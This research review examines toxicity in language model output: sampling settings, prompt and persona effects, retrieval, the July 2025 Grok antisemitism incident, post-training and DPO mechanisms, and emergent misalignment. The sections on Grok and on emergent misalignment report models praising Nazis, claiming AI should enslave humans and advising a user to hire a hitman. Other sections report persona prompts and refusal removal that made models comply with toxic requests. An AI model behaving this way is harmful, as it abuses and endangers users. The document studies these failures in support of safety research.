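Low temperature does not prevent hostile text after a hostile prompt, but these figures don't show whether it makes such text more common. Saglam and Kalogerias also tested GPT-2 Large at a temperature of 1, where 99.1% of the hostile prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. But they drew 25 samples per prompt instead of three, which would raise that percentage even if temperature had no effect.

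Temperature can also determine whether a detoxifying method works. One such method, SASA, lowers the probability of tokens likely to lead to toxic text. At a temperature of 1, it cut GPT-2 Large's figure on hostile prompts from 99.1% to 44.3%. At 0.1, SASA at the same strength cut it only from 63.9% to 62.1%. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that at low temperature the most likely token is so much more probable than the others that a modest adjustment rarely changes the choice. Another method, RAD, remained effective at low temperature.

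In *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), models wrote reader comments on news articles, a more ordinary kind of prompt. Profanity, as scored by Perspective, rose with temperature when a model wrote the comment directly, but not when it first chose a few keywords at high temperature and then wrote the comment at a lower one. This suggests that the extra profanity came from less likely word choices rather than a wider range of opinions. Direct comments also lost coherence sooner, so some of the profanity may have appeared in text that made little sense.

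Studies of related harms give mixed results. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that higher temperature made models agree more often with biased statements about Nepali society, while top-p had less effect. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) likewise found more harmful answers at higher temperatures in models trained to refuse. But *DIF* (2025), a test of implicit bias in multiple-choice answers, found no clear pattern across models. None of these tests measures how often a model writes hostile language.

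Users can't change the temperature on some models. According to *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 reasoning models accept only a temperature of 1.

### Could truncation explain Gopher's low rate?

Nucleus sampling at 0.9 could account for Gopher's halved toxicity rate, because most unprompted text begins in a civil context, where truncation removes insults.

Truncation can change the toxicity rate substantially even if it affects hostile and civil text only slightly differently. Suppose it discards 5% of the probability at each step. Only 0.6% of the 100-token passages that a model would write from its full distribution would then contain no discarded tokens. If each token in a toxic passage were 0.7% less likely to be kept than a token in a civil passage, the toxicity rate would roughly halve, because 0.993^100 is about 0.5.

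Evidence from other models is less clear. Dhamala and colleagues list the decoding settings used in ten earlier papers. Welbl and colleagues also used p = 0.9 for their C4 model, whose unprompted toxicity rate was close to the rate in its corpus. Either truncation had little effect, or it cancelled out some amplification.

Existing results can't settle the question because three of the ten listed papers don't report their decoding settings, and only one reports a temperature of 1 without truncation.

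Researchers could settle the question by running the unprompted test on an open model such as OLMo and drawing a second set of samples with p = 0.9. They would compare both sets with the training text that follows each start symbol. With 25,000 samples per setting, as many as Rae and colleagues drew, they could usually tell a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.6%.

If the baseline were 0.8% toxic, truncation would explain the whole gap if the truncated samples were toxic 0.4% of the time and the full-distribution samples 0.8%. If both sets of samples were toxic 0.4% of the time, something other than truncation would be the cause. A full-distribution rate well above the baseline would mean that the model amplifies toxicity and truncation hides it. People would need to read the flagged samples, since stray tokens are more common without truncation and could mislead the classifier.

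Researchers could also test the mechanism without generating any text. They would run toxic and civil training passages through the model and record how often the actual next token falls outside the nucleus at p = 0.9. A sampler with that setting could not reproduce a passage containing one such token. If these tokens were more common in toxic passages, and were often the hostile words themselves, truncation would be a likely cause of the lower rate.

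## How much does the prompt change the rate?

A few words of hostile context can raise a model's toxicity rate many times over, and a polite introduction can lower it. The mirroring account predicts both effects, because hostile writing tends to follow hostile writing in the training text too. Some papers conclude that models respond to hostile text with more hostility than people do, but they base this on poorly matched comparisons.

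### RealToxicityPrompts

Most prompted results come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection that Gehman and colleagues built from OpenWebText in 2020. They sampled 25,000 sentences from each of four equal bands of Perspective scores from 0 to 1. They split each sentence in half, into a prompt and a human continuation of about 12 tokens each, and scored the halves separately. About 22,000 of the prompts scored 0.5 or higher and count as toxic, and the other 77,000 as non-toxic.

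Five models then continued each prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens. The table shows the chance of at least one toxic continuation.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia label | 82% | 44% |

These figures understate the effect of a toxic prompt, because with such prompts the chance that at least one of 25 texts is toxic is already close to the maximum of 100%.

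A short prompt can outweigh other context. When CTRL had no prompt, it wrote far less toxic text if its input started with the label for Wikipedia, but the label made little difference once a prompt was added. Half a sentence from an ordinary web page is strong evidence that the text is not an encyclopaedia article, and the model seems to have relied on that evidence more than on the label.

Many of the non-toxic prompts are not typical civil text, so the alarming results for them may not apply to ordinary prompts. Half of the 100,000 full sentences scored 0.5 or higher, but only about 22,000 of the prompts did, so at least a third of the non-toxic prompts must be the openings of toxic sentences. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led all five models to produce at least one text scoring 0.9. Most of these prompts were toxic themselves or contained a cue that toxic text might follow,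 such as an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase like "full of". In tests by Saglam and Kalogerias, GPT-2 Large seldom wrote anything toxic when given the openings of Wikipedia sentences, though the low temperature and smaller number of samples also helped keep the rate low.

Banning offensive words does little to weaken the effect of a toxic prompt. When Gehman and colleagues stopped GPT-2 from using any word on a list of slurs and swear words, the chance of getting at least one toxic output in 25 samples from a toxic prompt fell only from 88% to 81%. With PPLM, a method that uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes, the chance was 49%, but in only ten samples per prompt, because the method was slow. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, that chance would rise to 81% in 25 samples, the same as with the word list.

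Newer open models also produce much more toxic text when the prompt is toxic. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* tested five base models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on prompts from the DecodingTrust benchmark. Its "toxicity probability" ranged from 87% to 99.5% for toxic prompts and from 6% to 22% for non-toxic ones. These figures are probably the share of prompts that led to toxic text. The paper calls them average scores, but they can't be, because many are higher than the maximum scores it reports for the same models. The paper also reports that the output often had the same kind of toxicity as the prompt. For example, prompts containing insults tended to produce insults, and sexual prompts tended to produce sexual text.

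### Larger models follow the prompt more closely

Gopher's developers gave their six models a tenth of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts and sampled 25 continuations of each, up to 100 tokens long. More toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations, and this effect was stronger in larger models, levelling off at around 7 billion parameters. Since unprompted toxicity had not increased with size, the result supports the idea that larger models are better at predicting which contexts hostile text is likely to follow.

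Small models sometimes score low for toxicity only because they can't stay on the subject of the prompt. One prompt, which accused a politician of racism and sexism, scored 0.86. The smallest model, with 44 million parameters, continued it with a confused passage about a campaign worker and the New York police, and this scored 0.10.

Model size had little visible effect on the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic. After toxic prompts, this chance was 85% for the smallest model, 91% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 89% for Gopher itself. After non-toxic prompts, it varied between 36% and 44% with no clear trend.

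At every model size, continuations were on average less toxic than their prompts. Human text would show the same pattern, so the drop doesn't show that the models avoid toxicity. Prompts are classed as toxic because they score high, and text selected for high scores will tend to score higher than the text that follows it, which can have any score.

The developers then tested Gopher as a chatbot. They turned the prompts into questions and introduced each one with a sample conversation and a description of Gopher as respectful, polite and inclusive. Toxicity no longer rose with model size. From 117 million parameters upwards it tended to fall slightly, except after the most toxic questions. The developers suggest that larger models may be better at following the polite introduction. Turning the prompts into questions could also have contributed, since a question about a hostile statement invites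 a different reply than an unfinished hostile statement does.

Another family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, behaved in much the same way. Without an introduction, toxicity rose with model size after both toxic and non-toxic prompts. Placing 14 sample conversations with a polite assistant before the prompt reduced toxicity, and after toxic prompts the reduction was greatest in the largest models. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, so the models' handling of hostile input must have come from the conversations' general tone.

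However, a polite introduction is a weak safeguard. Adversarial questions still led the chatbot version of Gopher to insult users and repeat discriminatory jokes, occasionally just after generating a statement that its instructions forbade this.

### Do models respond more harshly than people?

In *Aligned Probing* (2026), Waldis, Gautam and colleagues conclude that language models replicate and amplify toxicity more than people do. They gave about 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to six base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families. Averaged over six kinds of toxicity, the models' continuations scored 0.27 higher than the human continuations after toxic prompts and 0.03 lower after non-toxic prompts.

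In the table, the human scores come from subtracting the differences that Waldis and colleagues report from the models' scores.

| Kind of toxicity | Models, toxic prompts | People, toxic prompts | Models, non-toxic prompts | People, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General toxicity | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Profanity | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Insult | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
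| Sexually explicit | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Identity attack | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Threat | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Each model score is the highest of 25 continuations, while each human score comes from a single text. This difference alone could produce most of the gap. Suppose a person's continuations had toxicity scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.64. One continuation would score 0.32 on average, but the highest of 25 would average about 0.62. The difference of 0.30 would be close to the 0.35 gap between models and humans for general toxicity.

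For non-toxic prompts, even the maximum score for model continuations was slightly below the human score, so the typical model continuation must have been less toxic than the human one.

That doesn't show that models are more civil than people, because the human continuations in RealToxicityPrompts are unusual. Gehman and colleagues chose sentences by their overall toxicity and then cut them in half. If a toxic sentence has a civil first half, the toxicity is usually in the second half, so human writers look as if they often turn hostile without warning.

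To see the size of this effect, suppose that on the web 1% of first halves are toxic, 1% of second halves are toxic, and both halves are toxic in 0.2% of sentences. A sentence counts as toxic if either half is toxic, and a researcher builds a collection in which 50% of the sentences are toxic.

| First half | Second half toxic, on the web | Second half toxic, in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 20% | 20% |
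| Civil | 0.8% | 31% |

A toxic opening makes a toxic ending 25 times as likely on the web, but less likely in the collection. Gehman and colleagues found a slight negative correlation (−0.08) between the toxicity scores of openings and endings in their data.

A model that had learned the web's patterns perfectly would therefore tend to look more civil than people after civil prompts. It would still write some toxic endings, since certain openings make them likely. The example shows no bias after toxic prompts, but the real baseline is probably somewhat too high there too, because a civil ending can pull a whole sentence's score below 0.5, and Gehman and colleagues sampled a much smaller share of the sentences in that range.

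The table of human scores supports this explanation. Human-written endings scored lower after toxic prompts than after non-toxic ones for general toxicity, profanity and insults, but higher for threats, attacks on identity and sexually explicit text. Gehman and colleagues selected sentences by general toxicity, which is closely related to profanity and insults but only weakly related to the other three. The selection therefore had little influence on those three, and hostile openings led to more hostile endings, as expected.

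Waldis and colleagues also found that the toxicity of the models' text correlated much more strongly with the prompt's toxicity than the toxicity of the human continuations did. The same two problems affect this result. The selection weakens the human correlation, and using the highest score from 25 samples strengthens the models' correlation because it is a steadier measure than the score of a single text.

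The table may also err in the other direction, by understating how far the models' toxicity exceeds people's. The average toxicity of the prompts was 0.29 when Gehman and colleagues published them, but 0.19 in the sample that Waldis and colleagues used, probably because a newer version of Perspective scored it. The human continuations seem to have kept their original average of about 0.38. If their scores are still the ones from 2020, the human baseline is too high.

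Any paper that uses these sentence endings as its human baseline has the same problem, including Google's papers on its PaLM and GLaM models. If a model's toxicity rises with the prompt's toxicity while the human baseline stays flat, that may be because of how the sentences were chosen rather than how people write.

In the Facebook experiment by Kim and colleagues, people wrote more toxic comments after seeing extremely toxic ones. The experiment used random assignment, so its result avoids the selection problem in RealToxicityPrompts.

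Waldis and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict a prompt's toxicity from a model's activations. Among the models they compared, those whose activations carried more information about the prompt's toxicity wrote less toxic text. When they skipped OLMo's early layers one at a time, its output usually became more toxic. They conclude that recognising toxicity helps a model avoid it, although skipping a layer also damages much else that the model does.

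### Matching prompts to the training text

Seshadri and colleagues dealt with a similar baseline problem in their study of image generation, where almost all of the apparent amplification disappeared once they used the training captions as prompts. The remaining 0.68 percentage points somewhat understate the model's own amplification, because many captions stated the person's gender, and the generated images matched it 98% of the time. For captions that didn't state a gender, the amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small but is a better estimate of the model's behavior when the prompt leaves gender open.

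The wording of a prompt also affected the result. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Seshadri and colleagues used four such templates. After they matched the training captions to the templates as closely as they could, amplification was still statistically significant for two of the four, so a study with only one template could have reached either conclusion.

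Researchers could apply the same method to toxic text. They would take passages from a model's training corpus, or from similar text held out of training, and cut each one in half. The model would continue each first half once, and the researchers would compare its continuation with the original second half, cut to the same length. To get enough toxic prompts, they could select passages by the score of the first half alone, which would leave the human endings unbiased. About 6,500 toxic prompts would reliably distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 22%.

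Existing data could also give a better baseline. If researchers knew what share of OpenWebText sentences fell into each of the four toxicity bands, they could weight the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts to match. In the worked example, this would bring the rate of toxic endings after civil openings back down from 31% to 0.8%.

### Agreeing with offensive comments

A reply can be offensive without containing any hostile words. If someone posts a slur and a chatbot replies "I know, right?", a classifier that scores only the reply will rate it as non-toxic.

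In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied this by adding model replies to 2,000 Reddit threads. The replies came from GPT-3 and from DialoGPT, a smaller model trained on 147 million Reddit threads. Crowd workers then judged whether each comment was offensive and whether it agreed with earlier ones. Reddit users agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of inoffensive ones. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one.

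These percentages don't describe Reddit as a whole, because the researchers took half of the threads from forums known for toxic content and chose half for having an offensive last comment. But an automatic analysis of 5 million threads also found that users were about three times as likely to agree with offensive comments.

Baheti and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to reply to an offensive comment unless they agree with it. If so, the training text over-represents people who agree, because most readers who dislike a comment don't reply. A chatbot has to answer every comment, so one that perfectly mirrored Reddit's replies would agree with offensive comments more often than Reddit's readers do.

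The researchers also used automatic classifiers to compare how models and Reddit users replied to threads that ended in an offensive comment. Blender, a Facebook chatbot, was trained on Reddit threads and then on 5,000 polite conversations.

| Who replied | Offensive replies | Agreeing replies | Replies with words from a list of profanity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 29.8% | 21.0% | 16.6% | 13 |
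| DialoGPT | 29.6% | 13.8% | 5.6% | 9 |
| GPT-3 | 41.0% | 18.6% | 26.6% | 24 |
| Blender | 19.6% | 24.2% | 7.8% | 17 |

DialoGPT was offensive almost exactly as often as Reddit users, although its developers had removed threads containing offensive phrases from its training data. GPT-3 was offensive about 1.4 times as often, but its replies were nearly twice as long, which gave them more chances to include something offensive. The Reddit replies also came from a different set of 500 threads, because the threads used to test the models had no further human replies.

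Blender was the least offensive but agreed with comments most often. Human raters found the same pattern in replies to 250 of the threads, where 14% of Blender's replies were offensive and 26% agreed with the comment. Its polite training seems to have made it friendly to everyone, including people who had just posted abuse.

A model can match Reddit users' overall rate of offensive replies but differ in what those replies contain. In the 2,000 annotated threads, 66% of offensive replies by Reddit users contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 3% of DialoGPT's. Filtering DialoGPT's training data had removed most of the profanity but left much of the hostility. Reddit users offended both individuals and groups such as religious or LGBTQ people, while the models' offensive replies more often targeted individuals and women.

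### Personas

Users and developers can also tell a model to speak as a particular character. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) tested 90 personas on the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked it for remarks, mostly negative ones, about more than 120 subjects such as countries, religions and professions. They also had it continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows average Perspective scores.

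| Persona | Remarks on request, highest of five | RealToxicityPrompts, one continuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Sportspeople | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Having ChatGPT play an explicitly bad character raised the average toxicity score to roughly five or six times its usual level in both tests. Having it play a named historical figure had a much weaker effect on ordinary continuations. When it played dictators, it scored 0.40 if the researchers asked for negative remarks, but 0.16 if it was completing a sentence. Part of this difference arises because one test used the highest score of five samples and the other used a single sample.

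Giving ChatGPT a persona changed how hostile its answers were and also made it less likely to refuse. It complied with 13% of requests for toxic remarks without a persona, 86% as a dictator, and 96% as "a bad person".

The persona results don't show that ChatGPT exaggerated its training text. Novels, films and forum posts contain many cruel characters, and a model that had learned from them accurately would write cruel lines for such a character. Testing for exaggeration would require comparing the personas with human writing in the same voices, but Deshpande and colleagues compared them only with each other and with ChatGPT's default behaviour. They also tested a model that is now more than three years old.

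### Retrieved text

Some systems search a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the model's context. The user may never see these passages, but they can affect the toxicity of the output in the same way as a prompt.

Wang, Ping and colleagues tested this in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) using RETRO, a type of model that looks up similar passages as it writes. They trained a RETRO model with about 1.5 billion parameters and an ordinary model of the same size on the same corpus. They then used RealToxicityPrompts to measure the chance that at least one of several continuations from each model would be toxic.

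| Model | Passages from | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | – | 37% | 74% | 27% |
| RETRO | Its training corpus | 39–40% | 76–77% | 29–30% |
| RETRO | Wikipedia | 35% | 71–73% | 25–26% |

The two RETRO rows come from the same trained network, so the difference of four or five percentage points between them comes entirely from the passages it retrieved. Passages from the training corpus had an average toxicity score of 0.177, compared with 0.132 for passages from Wikipedia.

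Retrieval from the training corpus raised the toxicity probability by two or three points for both toxic and non-toxic prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that toxic prompts tend to retrieve toxic passages, which then make the output more toxic, but the figures provide only limited support for this. Choosing the least toxic of several retrieved passages hardly reduced toxicity, possibly because those passages were less relevant and the model gave them less weight.

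Retrieval had a small effect compared with the prompt. The ordinary model's figure was 47 points higher for toxic prompts than for non-toxic ones.

### Grok in July 2025

Hostile context can also affect a widely used chatbot. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI apologised and said an update containing "deprecated code" had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

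The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes xAI's more detailed explanation. The company traced the behaviour to a few lines of instructions telling Grok to be blunt without worrying about causing offence, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, as a human would. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases to be engaging. xAI said they also led it to reinforce leanings users had already expressed, including hate speech in the same thread. Musk similarly wrote, in a post quoted by CBS News, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

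If xAI's account is correct, the hateful replies came from the combination of the instructions and the threads. Telling a chatbot to match a post's tone does little harm when the post is about gardening, but amounts to requesting more hate when the post is hateful. Grok's own replies may have added to the problem, since a chatbot's earlier messages become part of the context for its later ones. CBS News reported that Grok admitted one of its errors several times and then continued making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

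This explanation fits the results from Reddit threads and personas, but it comes from the company responsible, and outsiders can't easily test it. Musk had announced a wider update to Grok a few days earlier, so other changes may also have contributed. The incident doesn't provide a toxicity rate, because the replies that attracted attention were the worst ones rather than a random sample.

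## What happens to the rate after a model is trained as an assistant?

Post-training can cut the share of a model's outputs that are toxic from about a quarter to almost none on the same kind of prompt. It trains the model to do something other than imitate its corpus, so an assistant's toxicity rate no longer indicates how much toxic text the model learned from. Most of the evidence suggests that the model retains the hostile language and a little further training can bring some of it back.

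### A new target

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining but a much smaller corpus of example answers. If the model imitates any text at this stage, it imitates these answers, which annotators are instructed to make safe and helpful.

Preference training drops the aim of matching a corpus. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices as a numerical reward, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high reward. A penalty with weight β discourages it from moving far from the model it started as. The ideal solution is

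new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

DPO aims at the same solution but learns directly from the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

If every toxic answer earns a reward 5β lower than every civil answer does, training divides the odds of a toxic answer by about 148. A prompt that produced toxic answers 90% of the time before training would produce them 5.7% of the time afterward, and a rate of 1% would fall to 0.007%.

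Calculating a model's original toxicity rate from its rate after training requires knowing the rewards. An output rate of 0.01% could come from an original rate of 1.5% and a reward gap of 5β, or from an original rate of 69% and a gap of 10β. Under the formula, the mix of toxic text can also change. If raters penalize slurs more than sarcasm, sarcasm will make up a larger share of the remaining toxic answers.

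### Llama 2 before and after

Meta tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on ToxiGen prompts at a temperature of 0.1. The table shows the share of toxic outputs from each.

| Parameters | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 21.25% | 0.00% |
| 13 billion | 26.10% | 0.00% |
| 34 billion | 21.19% | 0.02% |
| 70 billion | 24.60% | 0.01% |

About 0.2% of the documents in Llama 2's corpus counted as toxic. Dividing the 70-billion-parameter models' toxicity rates by that figure gives 123 for the base model and 0.05 for the chat model. These are not true amplification ratios, because the prompts were about social groups and the corpus score was an average over whole documents. But the two models share their pretraining, so the difference between them comes from what Meta did afterwards.

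According to *Llama 2*, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, along with safe answers to them. After training the model on a few thousand of these examples, Meta switched to RLHF with a separate reward model for safety. Meta also had the model answer prompts with an added instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", then trained it to give those answers without the instruction.

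Other developers' tuning had less effect on the same test. The rate fell from 14.5% to 7.9% for Falcon and from 22.3% to 16.3% for MPT, both open models with 7 billion parameters. Training a model to follow instructions therefore doesn't guarantee a rate near zero.

Llama 2's near-zero rate depends on the test. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,400 prompts, mostly from RealToxicityPrompts. A hate-speech classifier flagged 9.2% of the base model's outputs as toxic, and still flagged 6.3% of the chat model's. On the 1,000 most severe prompts, the rate roughly halved, from 15.2% to 7.8%. On 1,000 random prompts, it rose from 2.2% to 2.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The prompts were unfinished sentences, unlike the questions a chat model usually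 gets, and the classifier may have flagged some replies that repeated a prompt's offensive words in order to reject them.

### Newer models

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, published in 2026, compared two models with their instruction-tuned versions and also found large reductions in toxicity, though not to zero. Its figures are probably the shares of prompts that led to toxic text.

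| Model | Toxic prompts, base | Toxic prompts, tuned | Non-toxic prompts, base | Non-toxic prompts, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 62.8% | 20.3% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 79.3% | 21.7% | 4.7% |

Waldis and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of six models. Tuning lowered the average expected maximum toxicity from 0.62 to 0.33 on toxic prompts and from 0.25 to 0.09 on non-toxic ones. Tuned models often insert phrases like "as a helpful assistant", which could lead a classifier to rate a text as more polite. When the researchers excluded outputs with such phrases, toxicity rose slightly but stayed below that of the base models.

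On toxic prompts, the tuned models' highest toxicity score in 25 attempts was about the same as the score of a single human continuation. Their typical continuation must therefore have been less toxic than the human one.

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found similar average toxicity scores in open and closed models.

Developers of the most capable assistants tend to describe safety by how models respond to requests. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and some of the lowest rates of refusing benign ones among recent models. Anthropic describes the later Claude Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety tests as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5. These tests cover much more than hostile language. A model that politely explains how to commit fraud fails them without writing anything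 toxic, so the results can't be converted into a toxicity rate.

### Are the toxic parts still there?

A low output rate could mean that training has removed the model's ability to produce hostile language or only made that ability harder to trigger. To find out which, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*.

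Each layer of the model contains thousands of neurons, and an active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's representation of the text, which makes some words more likely to come next. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal representations, then found the 128 neurons whose output most resembled the direction the classifier used. Several of these neurons promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting the output of one of them at the last layer lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 especially provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

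They then detoxified the model with DPO, using pairs of civil and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means an identical direction. The toxic neurons could still promote the same words, but they were less active because small changes throughout the earlier layers shifted the text's representation away from the region that triggered them.

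For the prompt "So I'm starting to think she's full of", the original model's most likely next word was a swear word. After DPO, the most likely word was "it", and the swear word ranked third.

Lee and colleagues could also reverse the effect of the training on toxicity. When they made seven toxic neurons ten times as sensitive, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before the training, and the model became no worse at predicting ordinary text.

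Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that the weights barely change but dispute the role of the toxic neurons. In each of four models, they set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons to its average level after DPO and left everything else unchanged. This did not reproduce most of DPO's effect, which suggests that quietening these neurons is not the main mechanism.

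| Model | Toxicity score before DPO | After DPO | Share of the fall from toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% |

The rest of the effect came from tiny shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of them pushed the text towards toxicity less than before and the others pushed it more, so the overall push fell. When Yang and colleagues copied the changes in the first group into the original models, they reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in each one. Their account makes it look even less likely that training erases toxicity, because toxicity isn't confined to a few parts that could be removed.

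As a partial counterargument, Waldis and colleagues found that after DPO, simple classifiers could recover less information about toxicity from a model's upper layers. However, the models also lost information about unrelated properties, such as input length, so the loss looks more like general damage than the removal of hostile language.

### Harmless training can bring toxicity back

Further training on harmless text is another way to test whether post-training erases a model's hostile style or only suppresses it. If post-training had erased the style, the model would need new toxic examples to relearn it. Hawkins and colleagues briefly trained six tuned models on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content, updating only a small set of added weights. The table shows the share of toxic outputs on their 2,400 prompts.

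| Model | Base | Developer's tuned version | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 returned almost to their base rates. The hostile text can't have come from Dolly, so the models must have kept the ability to write it. Gemma 2B went well past its base rate, which simple suppression doesn't explain. Training on Dolly may have made it more likely to comply with any prompt, including a hostile one.

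Disabling refusals has less predictable effects. Hawkins and colleagues also tested versions that other people had modified to refuse less. One based on Llama 2 Chat produced toxic text 10% of the time, but one based on tuned Gemma 2 did so only 0.8%.

Suppression would also fit the finding that some toxic pretraining data can make later detoxification easier.

### Insecure code and hostile characters

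Training on a narrow task can also bring out a hostile character that the training examples never show, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported it in 2025 and describe the original experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and no comments. The model then gave harmful or malicious answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before. It praised Nazi ideology, claimed that AI should enslave humans, and suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1.

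Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance for a class. Because the code in the second case was identical, Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intent the answers imply. The model seems to have learned to write like the kind of bad person who would secretly give a customer dangerous code.

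Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect when they trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. To find the cause, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features, many of which people can interpret. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed some of its pretraining data, then compared the features before and after the training on incorrect advice.

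One feature controlled the behaviour more than any other. The web pages that activated it most strongly mainly contained quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the next most influential features concerned sarcasm.

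Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters during pretraining, including villains, and that training on bad advice makes the villains more active because they make bad advice more likely. The villains' other behaviour then becomes more likely too. The training examples contained no praise of Nazis, so the model's praise of them must have come from earlier training. Pretraining is the most likely source, since Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a base model with no post-training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the activity test questions produced in a model before the narrow training also helped predict how misaligned its later answers would be.

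How often such a character appears in the training text doesn't predict how easily it will return. Villains' speeches may be a tiny share of a corpus, yet a model can learn the character well enough to play it in half of its answers. The reported rates also measure misalignment rather than toxicity. Politely worded advice to hire a hitman counts as misaligned but could get a low toxicity score from Perspective.

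A little more training can reverse the measured change, but tests can miss problems that remain. Wang and colleagues took a model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, with four examples in each. Its misalignment fell to 0.1% when the new examples were secure code and to 0.5% when they were correct health advice. In another experiment, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though measured misalignment was still 0%. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. In its tests of GPT-4o, adding a code template to ordinary questions raised the rate of misaligned answers.

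### A narrower set of insults

When an assistant does write toxic text, its wording can differ from people's. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) asked five models to rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones, to produce training data for models that turn rude text into polite text (detoxifiers). They first altered the models' internal activity to stop them from refusing. For comparison, they used ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs toxic sentences written by people with neutral versions.

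The human sentences contained 390 different insults and swear words. The models' versions of the same sentences contained 293 to 367, or 6% to 25% fewer. Qwen3-32B used one swear word 15,413 times, almost six times as often as people did. That is also about two and a half times as often as people used their own most common term (6,080 times).

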